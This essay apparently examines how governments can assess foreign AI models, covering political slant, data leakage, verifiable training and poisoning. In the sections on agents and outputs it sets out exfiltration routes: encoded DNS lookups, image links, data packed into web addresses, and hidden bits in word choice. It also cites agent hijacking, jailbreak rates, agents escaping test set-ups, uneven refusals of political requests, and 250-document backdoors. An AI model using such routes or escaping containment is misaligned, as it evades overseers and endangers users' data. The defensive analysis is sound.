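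CAISI's main evaluations of Chinese models in 2026 have not scored political slant. Its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers capability, security and safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers hacking skill. The centre, now called CAISSI, is still responsible for looking for foreign influence and backdoors in rivals' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

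Beijing would have reason to discount these results. When CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to argue that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reports that his department and the State Department have also asked Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English, and scored how closely the answers followed Beijing's talking points. A comparable Chinese test of American models would score how closely their answers followed Washington's talking points.

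### Weak security is a different finding

The DeepSeek evaluation also found that DeepSeek's most secure model was more vulnerable than leading American models to agent hijacking and jailbreaking. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents running on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. Users jailbreak a model by wording a forbidden request so that the model complies. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

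Neither result is evidence of loyalty to China. The model follows hidden instructions no matter who wrote them, so a criminal in Brazil can hijack the agent as easily as a Chinese intelligence officer can. A Chinese agency could exploit this weakness, as it could have exploited the careless flaws in Huawei's equipment. That is a good reason to keep a hijackable model away from passwords, whichever country it comes from.

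Later results also suggest that weak security is an ordinary engineering problem. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. It held out longer against CAISI's own attacks than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American models. If weak security were a sign of loyalty to Beijing, GLM-5.2 would look less loyal than DeepSeek, even though their developers work under the same government.

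### Slant that the law requires

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. According to CEIAS, a provider submits 2,000 test questions to regulators before a public launch. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of the sensitive questions and wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration.

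A developer under these rules risks more from a bad answer than from an evasive one. CEIAS suspects that companies write the harmless questions themselves. If so, they can choose easy ones and let the model avoid anything close to a forbidden subject. This would explain why Kimi recites Chinese policy when asked about the opposition in another country, and it fits the finding that topics matter more than countries. But CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. CEIAS also asked each question only once per model and language.

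The United States also has rules on political content, though only for models the government buys. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. According to NIST, CAISI has since agreed to help the federal purchasing agency evaluate models for USAi, a shared government AI platform.

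The American order is much narrower. A developer that ignores it loses federal customers but can still offer its model to the public, while a Chinese provider that fails the test can't launch. But officials in both countries decide what counts as neutral, and an American developer that wants federal contracts may adjust the model it sells to everyone. An inspector in Beijing could reasonably ask for evaluations from before and after any adjustment.

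If a published law requires a model's political slant, the slant is an overt loyalty rather than a secret one, unless another company sells the model under a new name without disclosing its origin.

### Slant that comes from the training text

A model can also pick up a slant that no developer wanted. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, contain passages matching articles that the Chinese state scripted or selected. These documents make up 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection and are about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news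 sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued training Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese, on 6,400 state-scripted articles. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news or ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. This comparison separates the effect of state scripting from that of the general tone of writing in Chinese.

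The researchers couldn't retrain closed models, so they asked each one the same questions in Chinese and English and had a judge pick the answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. If language made no difference, the Chinese answer would win half the time. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, among four American models, the Chinese answer won 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Waight and colleagues report that human judges who did not know which answer was which chose the Chinese one in 75.3% of comparisons.

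Those four models are old. *Model Audit*, an online update, repeats the test on nine models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 828 questions and six judges, one of them Chinese. The Chinese answers were again more favourable for every model. Messing, one of the researchers, adds that newer models complete phrases from state media at higher rates than the older ones.

The update also shows that the language gap can detect an effect of training text but can't rank models by slant. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China won only 59% of the time, which makes it look better than the American models. The gap was small because its English answers were already strongly favourable to Beijing. When the researchers compared models with one another, V4 Pro was the most pro-China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Odds of 40 to 1 correspond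 to winning about 98% of the time.

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, and nobody has shown that Beijing planted anything in the American models. They worry that states will learn to do it on purpose. The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, the American models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. StopFake reports that in an audit of seven questions about the war in Ukraine, DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims. It seems unlikely that DeepSeek set out to serve Moscow only when answering in Russian.

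Training text can carry American influence into Chinese models too. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained the base version of V3 only on web pages and e-books, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A Chinese official who fears American values in AI would have to check Chinese models as well.

American models sometimes apply foreign speech restrictions too. Working from Australia, Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten models for political criticism such as protest flyers. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so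 a developer can avoid this behaviour.

### Would a planted slant look different?

A state that deliberately planted a slant would gain more from slightly biasing advice that few people check, such as which supplier a ministry should choose, than from slanting answers about Tiananmen Square, which every tester asks about. CEIAS got clear answers from all four models on most economic and technological topics, which is mildly reassuring. But it graded answers for slogans and changes of subject, so it would miss a model that only listed the Chinese supplier first.

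*Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, contains the closest thing to a suspicious tilt. They asked the online version of Kimi K2 Thinking to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Its first choice was repeatedly a study tour of Xinjiang run by universities, one of which has worked with the regional government on publicity. When they asked about Tibetan or Taiwanese programmes, Kimi offered several international sources instead. Somebody may have trained Kimi to do this, or the tour could simply be publicised well enough to rank high in the online version's web searches. The researchers could not establish that the regional government was behind the tour.

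As with flawed code, the stage of training at which a slant appears is better evidence of its cause. Slant from web text should already be present in the base model, the version before post-training. Slant from legal duties should mostly appear during post-training and should concern the subjects that regulators list. If a slant appears during post-training and favours the home government on subjects that no law mentions, the developer needs to explain it. Some Chinese companies publish their base models, so outsiders can make part of this comparison, but only the developer can make it for closed American models.

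Testers have also tried to make models reveal their instructions. Colville and colleagues wrote the start of a Qwen3 model's private reasoning, stopping where the model would list its rules for answers about China. The model continued with rules such as staying positive and avoiding criticism. This is weak evidence by itself because models often invent confessions, but a comparison with other countries strengthens it. According to CEIAS, China Media Project tried the same approach with questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, and Qwen3 listed rules that called for neutral and objective answers.

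An inspector can look for slant in a model's internal activity instead of relying on the model to report it. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Party-alignment feature in a Chinese model and an American-exceptionalism feature in an American one. Each feature is tied to its own country rather than to propaganda or national pride in general. When the researchers strengthened the features while asking about other countries, the Chinese model started talking about the Communist Party and the American model about American exceptionalism. An inspector could record how active such a feature is on thousands of ordinary questions without needing an answer key. But the experiment doesn't show how much the features affect answers when no one strengthens them, and both could come from ordinary training text.

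### Can another developer remove it?

If a customer could reliably train the slant out, it would matter much less who put it there. Two findings seem to conflict on whether this is possible.

In a study funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including original Chinese models and products that companies elsewhere had built on them. None was completely free of official Chinese guidance. NurAI, a Malaysian model built on DeepSeek V3, gave a balanced answer in English when asked about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", the model replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. A model from the Japanese company Abeja, built on Qwen2.5, wrote in one answer about Xinjiang that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position.

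In July 2026 the American company CTGT reported the opposite result after using the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to train a smaller "student" model for financial work. CTGT expected the student to inherit some censorship, but *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it did not. A DeepSeek model's answer stated that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student's answer stated that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one that was not about China, and used judges from four American companies. It tested only one teacher and one student, and did not establish why the censorship did not carry over.

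The two groups probably changed the models in different ways. Abeja and NurAI started from Chinese weights and adjusted them, so anything they did not train away stayed in the model. CTGT trained a new model on DeepSeek's answers. If those answers were mostly about option prices and cash flows, they contained few examples of the official line for the student model to copy. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers about Chinese history might well copy that line.

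How much slant remains also depends on how hard the developer tries to remove it. Abeja wanted a small, accurate Japanese model for factories and offices, and had no particular reason to spend money on questions about Xinjiang. Its failure shows what happens when a developer leaves the slant alone, not how hard it is to remove. Colville and colleagues blame the cost of retraining, and point out that most developers don't know enough about Chinese politics to recognise the subtler guidance. Developers who "uncensored" R1 in early 2025 concentrated on its refusals, so the model answered more questions, but many of the new answers still followed the official line.

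The groups also set different standards for success. Colville and colleagues tested whether any guidance remained, and varied the language and wording to find it. CTGT tested whether the student behaved better than its teacher on a fixed set of questions. Both groups can be right about the same model. If a retrained model lapses on 2% of sensitive questions, a tester who asks 152 of them should expect about three lapses, which would hardly affect the average. But the tester also has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one lapse, which is enough to conclude that the model is not completely free of guidance.

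How easily censorship can be removed also depends on which part of the system causes it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that in DeepSeek's app, filters on the company's servers can interrupt or overwrite an answer after the model has begun writing it. A customer who downloads the weights avoids those filters. The slant in the weights is harder to remove, but the paper cites researchers who removed the parameters most associated with censorship and kept most of R1's other abilities. It concludes that the censorship is neither a "thin detachable mask" nor a permanent part of the model.

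Running a model outside its developer's servers doesn't always make its answers more balanced. When Colville and colleagues ran Kimi K2 Thinking from its published weights, without web access, it kept closely to the Chinese government's line. Moonshot's online version gave balanced answers to some of the same questions because it could search foreign sources, although a filter cut off other answers. An inspecting state should therefore test the version it will use, with the same search tools.

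A better experiment would start with one Chinese model and make several descendants, including one with its refusals removed, one retrained on political questions, and a new model trained only on the original's answers. Testers would then give all of them the same questions in several languages, with misspellings. Hirundo's retraining of Qwen3-Coder, which also narrowed the gap in code quality, would be a natural addition. Until somebody does this, a government that adapts a Chinese model should assume that some slant remains and test for it again after every change, including compression. Some studies that Colville and colleagues cite found that after developers removed a model's censorship, storing its weights less precisely to save memory could bring the censorship back.

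## Stopping a model from sending data home

A state that runs a downloaded model on a machine with no network connection doesn't have to trust the developer's promises about data, because nothing leaves the machine unless somebody carries it out. A customer of a hosted service can't get that assurance, because it can't see what happens to the text it sends.

### Where a prompt goes

If an official pastes a confidential report into the developer's own app and asks for a summary, the app encrypts the report and sends it to the developer's servers, which decrypt it so the model can process it. Encryption protects the report from eavesdroppers on the way but not from the developer, which can store it, train on it, or give it to a government that demands it. The app can also send information directly to other companies.

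If the model has open weights, a cloud company in another country can run it. Users' data then goes to that company, and reaches the developer only if the company forwards it. A Dutch ministry could use a Chinese model this way without sending anything to China, but it would have to trust the cloud company and that company's government. Moving the model doesn't change its answers. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, asked models offered by European companies about subjects sensitive in Beijing. GLM, a Chinese model available from the French company Mistral, refused or gave propaganda in 47% of its English answers and 64% of its Chinese ones.

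On an isolated machine, the report goes from the keyboard into memory, the processor computes the summary, and the summary appears on the screen. The data goes nowhere else unless the chips themselves leak it.

| Set-up | Who can read the prompt | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer and anyone it shares data with | What leaves the user's device |
| Open-weight model on a cloud company's servers | The cloud company and anyone it shares data with | What leaves the user's device, and whatever the cloud company lets auditors see |
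| Isolated machine | People with access to the machine | Everything that goes in or out |

### What regulators found in DeepSeek's app

In April 2025 South Korea became the first country to publish findings from an investigation of DeepSeek's service, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the app had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without telling users or asking for their consent. One of the Chinese companies was Volcano, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It received the text of users' prompts and details of their devices and networks. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to fix security weaknesses and improve the app, but the commission saw no need to send whole prompts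 for that.

Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports the commission's estimate that the transfers affected about 1.5 million users in one month. That number looks like the app's 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days. If so, the commission counted each person who used the app every day as 30 users, and the real number of people was smaller.

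Two kinds of evidence supported the findings. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that investigators detected the app silently contacting ByteDance servers. DeepSeek also handed over documents about its transfers abroad. Watching an app's traffic can prove that it sends data to a company, but can't rule out that the company gets data by another route. If DeepSeek had collected the prompts and forwarded them to Volcano from its own servers, testing the app would have shown only traffic to DeepSeek.

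The findings concern undisclosed sharing between companies, and they don't show that the Chinese government read anything. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further that month, alleging that DeepSeek passes American users' data to the Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, which Washington lists as a Chinese military company. Such a connection would give the Chinese state a chance to read the data, but wouldn't prove that it did. The head of the Korean investigation pointed out that ChatGPT and other services also send data abroad, and faulted DeepSeek for not telling users or getting their permission.

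Italy's data protection authority acted faster and on less evidence. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China, according to a press release, Garante privacy's *IA* (2025). DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, relies on DeepSeek's failure to answer the main questions and on its privacy policy, which said the company stored users' data in China.

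That kind of admission is usually better evidence than a denial, because a company has little reason to invent a fact that will drive customers away. But a privacy policy can overstate what a company collects as well as understate it. DeepSeek's policy also said the company recorded the patterns and rhythm of users' typing. The company later said it had never done so anywhere and had written the clause while still designing the service.

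DeepSeek fixed much of what the Korean commission had complained about. In March it began letting users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and on 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano. By 28 April the app was back in Korean app stores, with a privacy policy in Korean that disclosed the transfers to four foreign companies and let users refuse them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

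The commission had also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts that Volcano already held. An official said at the relaunch that the commission had not yet verified the deletion and needed to see documents first. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, an entry in a database of regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. Documents can show that a company deleted one copy of the data, but they can hardly rule out that someone kept another.

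### China's warning about relays

Chinese users of American models have a similar problem, with an added intermediary. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially supports users in mainland China, so many developers there use relay services, which give access to many models through one interface and often charge less. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security issued a warning about these services on 8 June 2026. The ministry said that some relays were legitimate but that others kept users' data without adequate encryption, so sensitive information could leak or be sold.

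An ordinary relay can read every prompt it passes on to the American developer. The developer sees only the relay's account, which may hide the user's name, but a prompt that contains a company's source code may still identify the company. The ministry's complaint is about the relays and is not evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI misuse Chinese data. An audit of Anthropic's servers wouldn't cover the relay, so even a flawless one wouldn't reassure these users.

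A Chinese agency could avoid both companies by downloading an American open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and running it on its own computers. It could not do this with Claude or OpenAI's strongest models, because their weights are not public.

### Code that arrives with the weights

South Korea's regulator treated DeepSeek's open models differently from its app. According to another article in The Asia Business Daily, the commission's chair called companies' use of open-source models, which include DeepSeek's, "something to be encouraged", as long as the authorities watched for security problems. This makes sense because weights, unlike the app, can't send anything by themselves, although a download often contains more than weights.

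Opening a model file can be dangerous. Python's pickle format, which developers long used for models, can include instructions for rebuilding the stored data, and the program that opens the file may carry them out. An attacker can add an instruction that installs spyware, which then runs before the model answers any questions. The safetensors format prevents this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. If an agency can get a model only as a pickle file, it should convert the file to safetensors on a spare machine with no network connection, because the conversion requires opening the file.

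Some models also come with their own Python code, usually because their design is too new for the standard software. The agency's programmers should read this code before anyone runs it, or wait until the standard software supports the model. Reading it is a much smaller job than the one Britain's inspectors faced with Huawei, because the code only has to describe how to run one model.

The programs around the model need the same attention. They often connect to the internet for ordinary reasons, such as checking for updates. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, sends its maintainers anonymous statistics about hardware and settings unless the operator switches this off. The hidden location check in Claude Code was also in the surrounding software. Reviewing all of these programs takes a lot of work, and each update brings new code to review.

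A firewall can block all outbound connections except those on a short list. Because it runs on a separate device, spyware that takes over the model's machine can't turn it off. The firewall also has to restrict internet address lookups, because they can carry data out. For example, a program could look up "k7f3.example.com", where "k7f3" is a piece of an encoded secret, and whoever runs example.com would receive it.

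A model can also leak data through a chat window that loads pictures from the web. Its answer could include a picture link with part of the conversation in the address. When the user's browser fetches the picture, it sends that text to whoever owns the website. This leak depends on both the behaviour of the weights and a program that fetches pictures. The operator can prevent this leak by turning off outside images.

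### Agents need a way out

An agent is harder to contain because it often needs connections to do its job. The model writes a request, such as "send this email" or "open this page", and the surrounding program carries it out. A backdoor or a hijacker's hidden instructions could make the model request something harmful. Such instructions often worked on DeepSeek's models in the American government's tests.

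An agent without email can still send data out if it can browse the web. A web address can easily hold 2,000 characters, and the website receives all of them. A 100-page document has about 300,000 characters, so an agent could send out the whole document by requesting 150 web pages. This traffic might look like ordinary research.

The usual control is to log every tool call in full, using a separate program that the agent can't alter. Investigators can then see what the agent sent and where, but usually only after the data has gone, and a model could disguise a secret as an ordinary search. Important actions, such as emailing a new address, therefore need a person's approval first. It is safer still to let no agent both read confidential files and use the web or email. But many of the most useful jobs, such as answering letters from the public with information from internal records, require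 both kinds of access.

### The European Union's tests

In October 2026, the EU's cyber security agency (ENISA) and the European Commission's science service (the Joint Research Centre) confirmed that they were testing Chinese open-weight models (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). The Joint Research Centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences.

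As long as the centre's computers block outbound traffic, it doesn't have to believe anything the developers say about data, and the developers can't learn which questions it asks. Keeping the questions secret also protects the test, because a developer that knew them could train its next model to pass.

The same study covers leading American models. To test a closed one, the centre would normally have to send its questions to the developer or a cloud company, whereas it only had to download the Chinese models. The European Commission (2026) plans to work with ENISA on a blueprint for "structured access" to the most advanced AI for cyber security.

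Isolation solves only part of the problem, and a Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the centre's tests. The Commission also doesn't plan to use the models in its daily work. A ministry would therefore learn from a good result that a model is capable, but would learn little about whether it has a backdoor.

ENISA and the centre are also building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where energy companies, banks and hospitals can try AI tools on mock networks. Testers could put invented secrets on such a network and watch whether an agent tries to send them anywhere. However, an agent with a hidden trigger might not try this until it reached a real network.

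The plan for the platform followed several cases of AI agents breaking out of their test set-ups. Stanciuc notes that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Testers should therefore not rely on software alone to contain a very capable agent. It is safer to run the agent on a machine with no physical connection to the outside.

### What people carry out

An isolated model is useful only if people can use its output elsewhere. If that output is a program, the agency will probably run it on a connected computer, where a security hole would let attackers in. The program could also send data home through a function with a harmless name such as "usage statistics". The agency should therefore review the code as if an unknown contractor had written it, and block the finished program's outbound traffic. Both precautions are needed whether or not the model writes worse code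 for particular customers.

Advice is harder to filter. A firewall can't stop an official from acting on a slanted memo the model wrote. Isolating the model may even make the slant worse, as it did with Kimi K2 Thinking, because it removes access to web search.

A model could in principle also hide a message in text that the agency will publish. If it chose between two equally good wordings in each sentence, a 40-sentence press release would carry 40 bits, enough to spell a five-letter code name. The principal would only have to read the release. This would take an unusually capable and disloyal model. An agency worried about this can have a person or a second model reword the text before publication.

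## Proving how the model was trained

The developer could show the inspecting state how it trained the model. If the state knows exactly which text the model learned from, and can confirm that the developer used nothing else, it can look for sabotage in that text, which people can read, instead of searching the finished weights.

Britain asked Huawei to show binary equivalence, meaning that the software running on its equipment was built from the source code Britain had inspected. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) applies the idea of repeatable software builds to AI. A model has no source code in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent is the training data, the training code, and a record of the run, including the random starting weights and the order in which the model saw the data. Rebuilding a model takes far longer than compiling a program, and the second build rarely matches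 the first.

### Why a second run gives different weights

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

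Training consists largely of such sums. GPUs, the chips used for training, split each sum into parts and add them in an order that depends on the type and number of chips. Chips from different makers also round differently. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences build up. Number formats with fewer digits make training cheaper but increase these differences. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that spreading a model over four chips instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted words in a 4-bit format as in a common 16-bit one.

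An honest developer's rerun can therefore fail to reproduce the original weights, and a dishonest developer can blame any mismatch on rounding. Engineers can prevent such mismatches by making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports identical results from three types of Nvidia chip, using models with up to 117 million parameters.

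Some developers now make their training deterministic for their own reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's training software is deterministic, with little loss of speed, because this makes faults easier to trace. DeepSeek can therefore probably repeat parts of its training exactly. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in the industry, although it can cut training speed by up to 37.9%.

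That may not help a rival government, because a run that repeats perfectly on one kind of chip can produce a different result on another. American export controls have restricted which Nvidia chips China can buy, so an inspector in Beijing might not be able to use the same hardware as an American developer. Two projects from 2026 address this problem.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and published a hash for each of its 80,957 training steps. Anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and should get the same bits. This reproducibility made training about five times slower than usual. Replaying the whole run on one of the 48 chips that Gensyn used would take more than three years, so the company wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.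 The replay relies on Gensyn's proprietary software library, which a suspicious government would also need to examine.

Rhyner and colleagues' method adds much less overhead, increasing the time per step by 12% to 61% in their larger tests. With it, 4-bit training of an 8-billion-parameter model gives identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips. The researchers ran it for only 200 steps, so nobody has yet shown that it works for a full training run.

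### Proof of training data

Rerunning everything would cost as much as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper check that doesn't need identical bits. It has five steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of every document in its training data, combines the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result to get a "seed". The seed determines both the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents.
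2. The developer trains the model and regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. The developer gives the inspector the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The inspector recomputes the seed and confirms that it produces the reported starting weights and order.
4. The inspector runs quick tests on every segment. A model does unusually well on text it has just read, so each checkpoint should show the strongest memory of the segment before it. The inspector also looks for segments in which the weights moved unusually far.
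5. The inspector reruns the suspicious segments and some random ones, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

The seed makes it hard to invent a clean history for a sabotaged model. Without it, the developer could choose starting weights already close to the sabotaged ones and claim they were random, or write documents designed to push the weights there. The seed makes the order of the training documents depend on their text, so changing one letter in one document reshuffles them all.

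A developer that faces a rival state should also publish a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it saves it. The inspector can then pick the random segments, and the developer can't rewrite the ones the inspector picks.

Because of rounding, the last step allows for a small error:

error = distance between the rerun's weights and the reported weights ÷ average distance that the weights moved during the segment in the two runs

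If the weights move about 100 units in each run and end up 2 units apart, the error is 2%. The inspector accepts any error below a tolerance, which it sets by rerunning honest segments several times.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The quick tests used 1.3% as much compute as the training. They exposed a false history made by joining two training runs and detected when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used. The memory test could not find extra documents, because an inspector can't test for text it doesn't know about. But when the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount, and a rerun confirmed the discrepancy.

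### How many segments to rerun

Suppose the developer has altered 5 of 1,000 segments, the quick tests show nothing, and a rerun always exposes an altered segment. An inspector who reruns 100 segments at random misses all five with probability

(900/1,000) × (899/999) × (898/998) × (897/997) × (896/996) ≈ 0.59

and so has a 41% chance of catching at least one. To raise that to 95%, the inspector has to rerun 450 segments, or nearly half of the training.

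| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching one by rerunning 100 | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | More than 99% | 57 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 1 | 10% | 950 |

If a state initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer altered five segments, 100 clean reruns lower that estimate only to about 13%, while 450 lower it to about 1.2%.

Random checks work well against a developer that cheats throughout training, for example by hiding a large collection of military texts, but a saboteur may need to alter only one segment to plant a backdoor, and random checks may miss it. Even if the inspector reruns the right segment, the difference may fall within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions of data or small direct edits to the weights, either of which could plant a backdoor.

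Exact replay removes the tolerance, so one extra document would almost certainly change the hash. To catch the change, an inspector would still have to replay the segment of training that included the document. The final segments are worth checking every time, because later training can weaken a backdoor, so a saboteur would prefer to plant it late.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data by attempting tasks and receiving scores. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this among the method's limits. The data doesn't exist before training starts, so the developer can't turn it into a seed. The gap is serious because developers use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training, where a saboteur could reward a model for serving a principal. A developer could still log every attempt and score and let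 the inspector replay them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes software that makes reinforcement learning fully repeatable. The inspector would then have to read the scoring rules as carefully as the data.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a computation is correct without revealing the data behind it. In theory, Anthropic could use one to prove to Beijing that Claude's weights came from a particular dataset and training program without handing over the weights, the dataset or the program.

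*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes the procedure. The developer publishes a short cryptographic commitment to its data and starting weights, so it can't change either later. It then selects each batch of data by a method the inspector can verify, and proves for every training step that the new weights follow from the old ones and that batch. Finally, it combines these proofs into one short proof that is quick to check.

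Producing the proofs takes far longer than the training itself. The table gives the largest models and lowest costs in recent work.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training step on 64 examples | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 15 minutes, plus 4 to commit |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion | 4 minutes, plus 9 to commit |
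| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a 512-token text | 13 billion | 2 minutes, plus about 30 to commit once |

The zkDL figure comes from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), and the Kaizen figure comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The two systems proved the training of different kinds of network, so their speeds aren't directly comparable.

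*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a 13-billion-parameter model, but its proof covers only a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The proof doesn't show how the developer made the original model. At the speed reported for the largest model, proving fine-tuning on 10,000 examples would take one chip about 93 days, although checking each step takes less than four seconds.

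Proving the original training would take much longer. OPEN-1B, a small model by current standards, was trained on about 98 million sequences of text. If each sequence took as long to prove as one example did for the smallest model Liao and colleagues tested, one chip would need about 860 years to prove them all. Liang and colleagues say it is impractical to prove every training step for large language models with current techniques.

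Their own system avoids the problem by proving how well the finished model performs instead. The developer commits to the weights, the inspector chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. The time in the table is an estimate they got by timing parts of the proof separately. Beijing could use such a system to test a closed American model and know that the developer had not swapped in a better-behaved one. But the developer would see the test questions, and the test would miss a hidden trigger just as an ordinary test would.

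Even with faster chips, a proof that the developer used its data correctly wouldn't show that the data is harmless if the inspecting state can't read it. The developer could also prove that its data follows certain rules, for example that every document comes from an approved collection. *ZKPROV* (2025) takes a related approach by tying a model to a dataset that a designated authority has approved, without proving every training step. To use this approach, Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on an authority.

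### An honest run on poisoned data

A model can have a backdoor even if the developer discloses all of its training and the inspector reruns every step and gets exactly the same weights. This can happen if the documents that planted the backdoor were in the declared data. An outsider may have put them on the web without the developer's knowledge, or the developer may have included them on purpose.

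Poisoning a model doesn't take many documents. The 250-document result that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models with up to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then random words, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

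Inserting 250 poisoned documents was enough to install the backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Inserting 100 was not enough. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data in smaller experiments with backdoors that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests.

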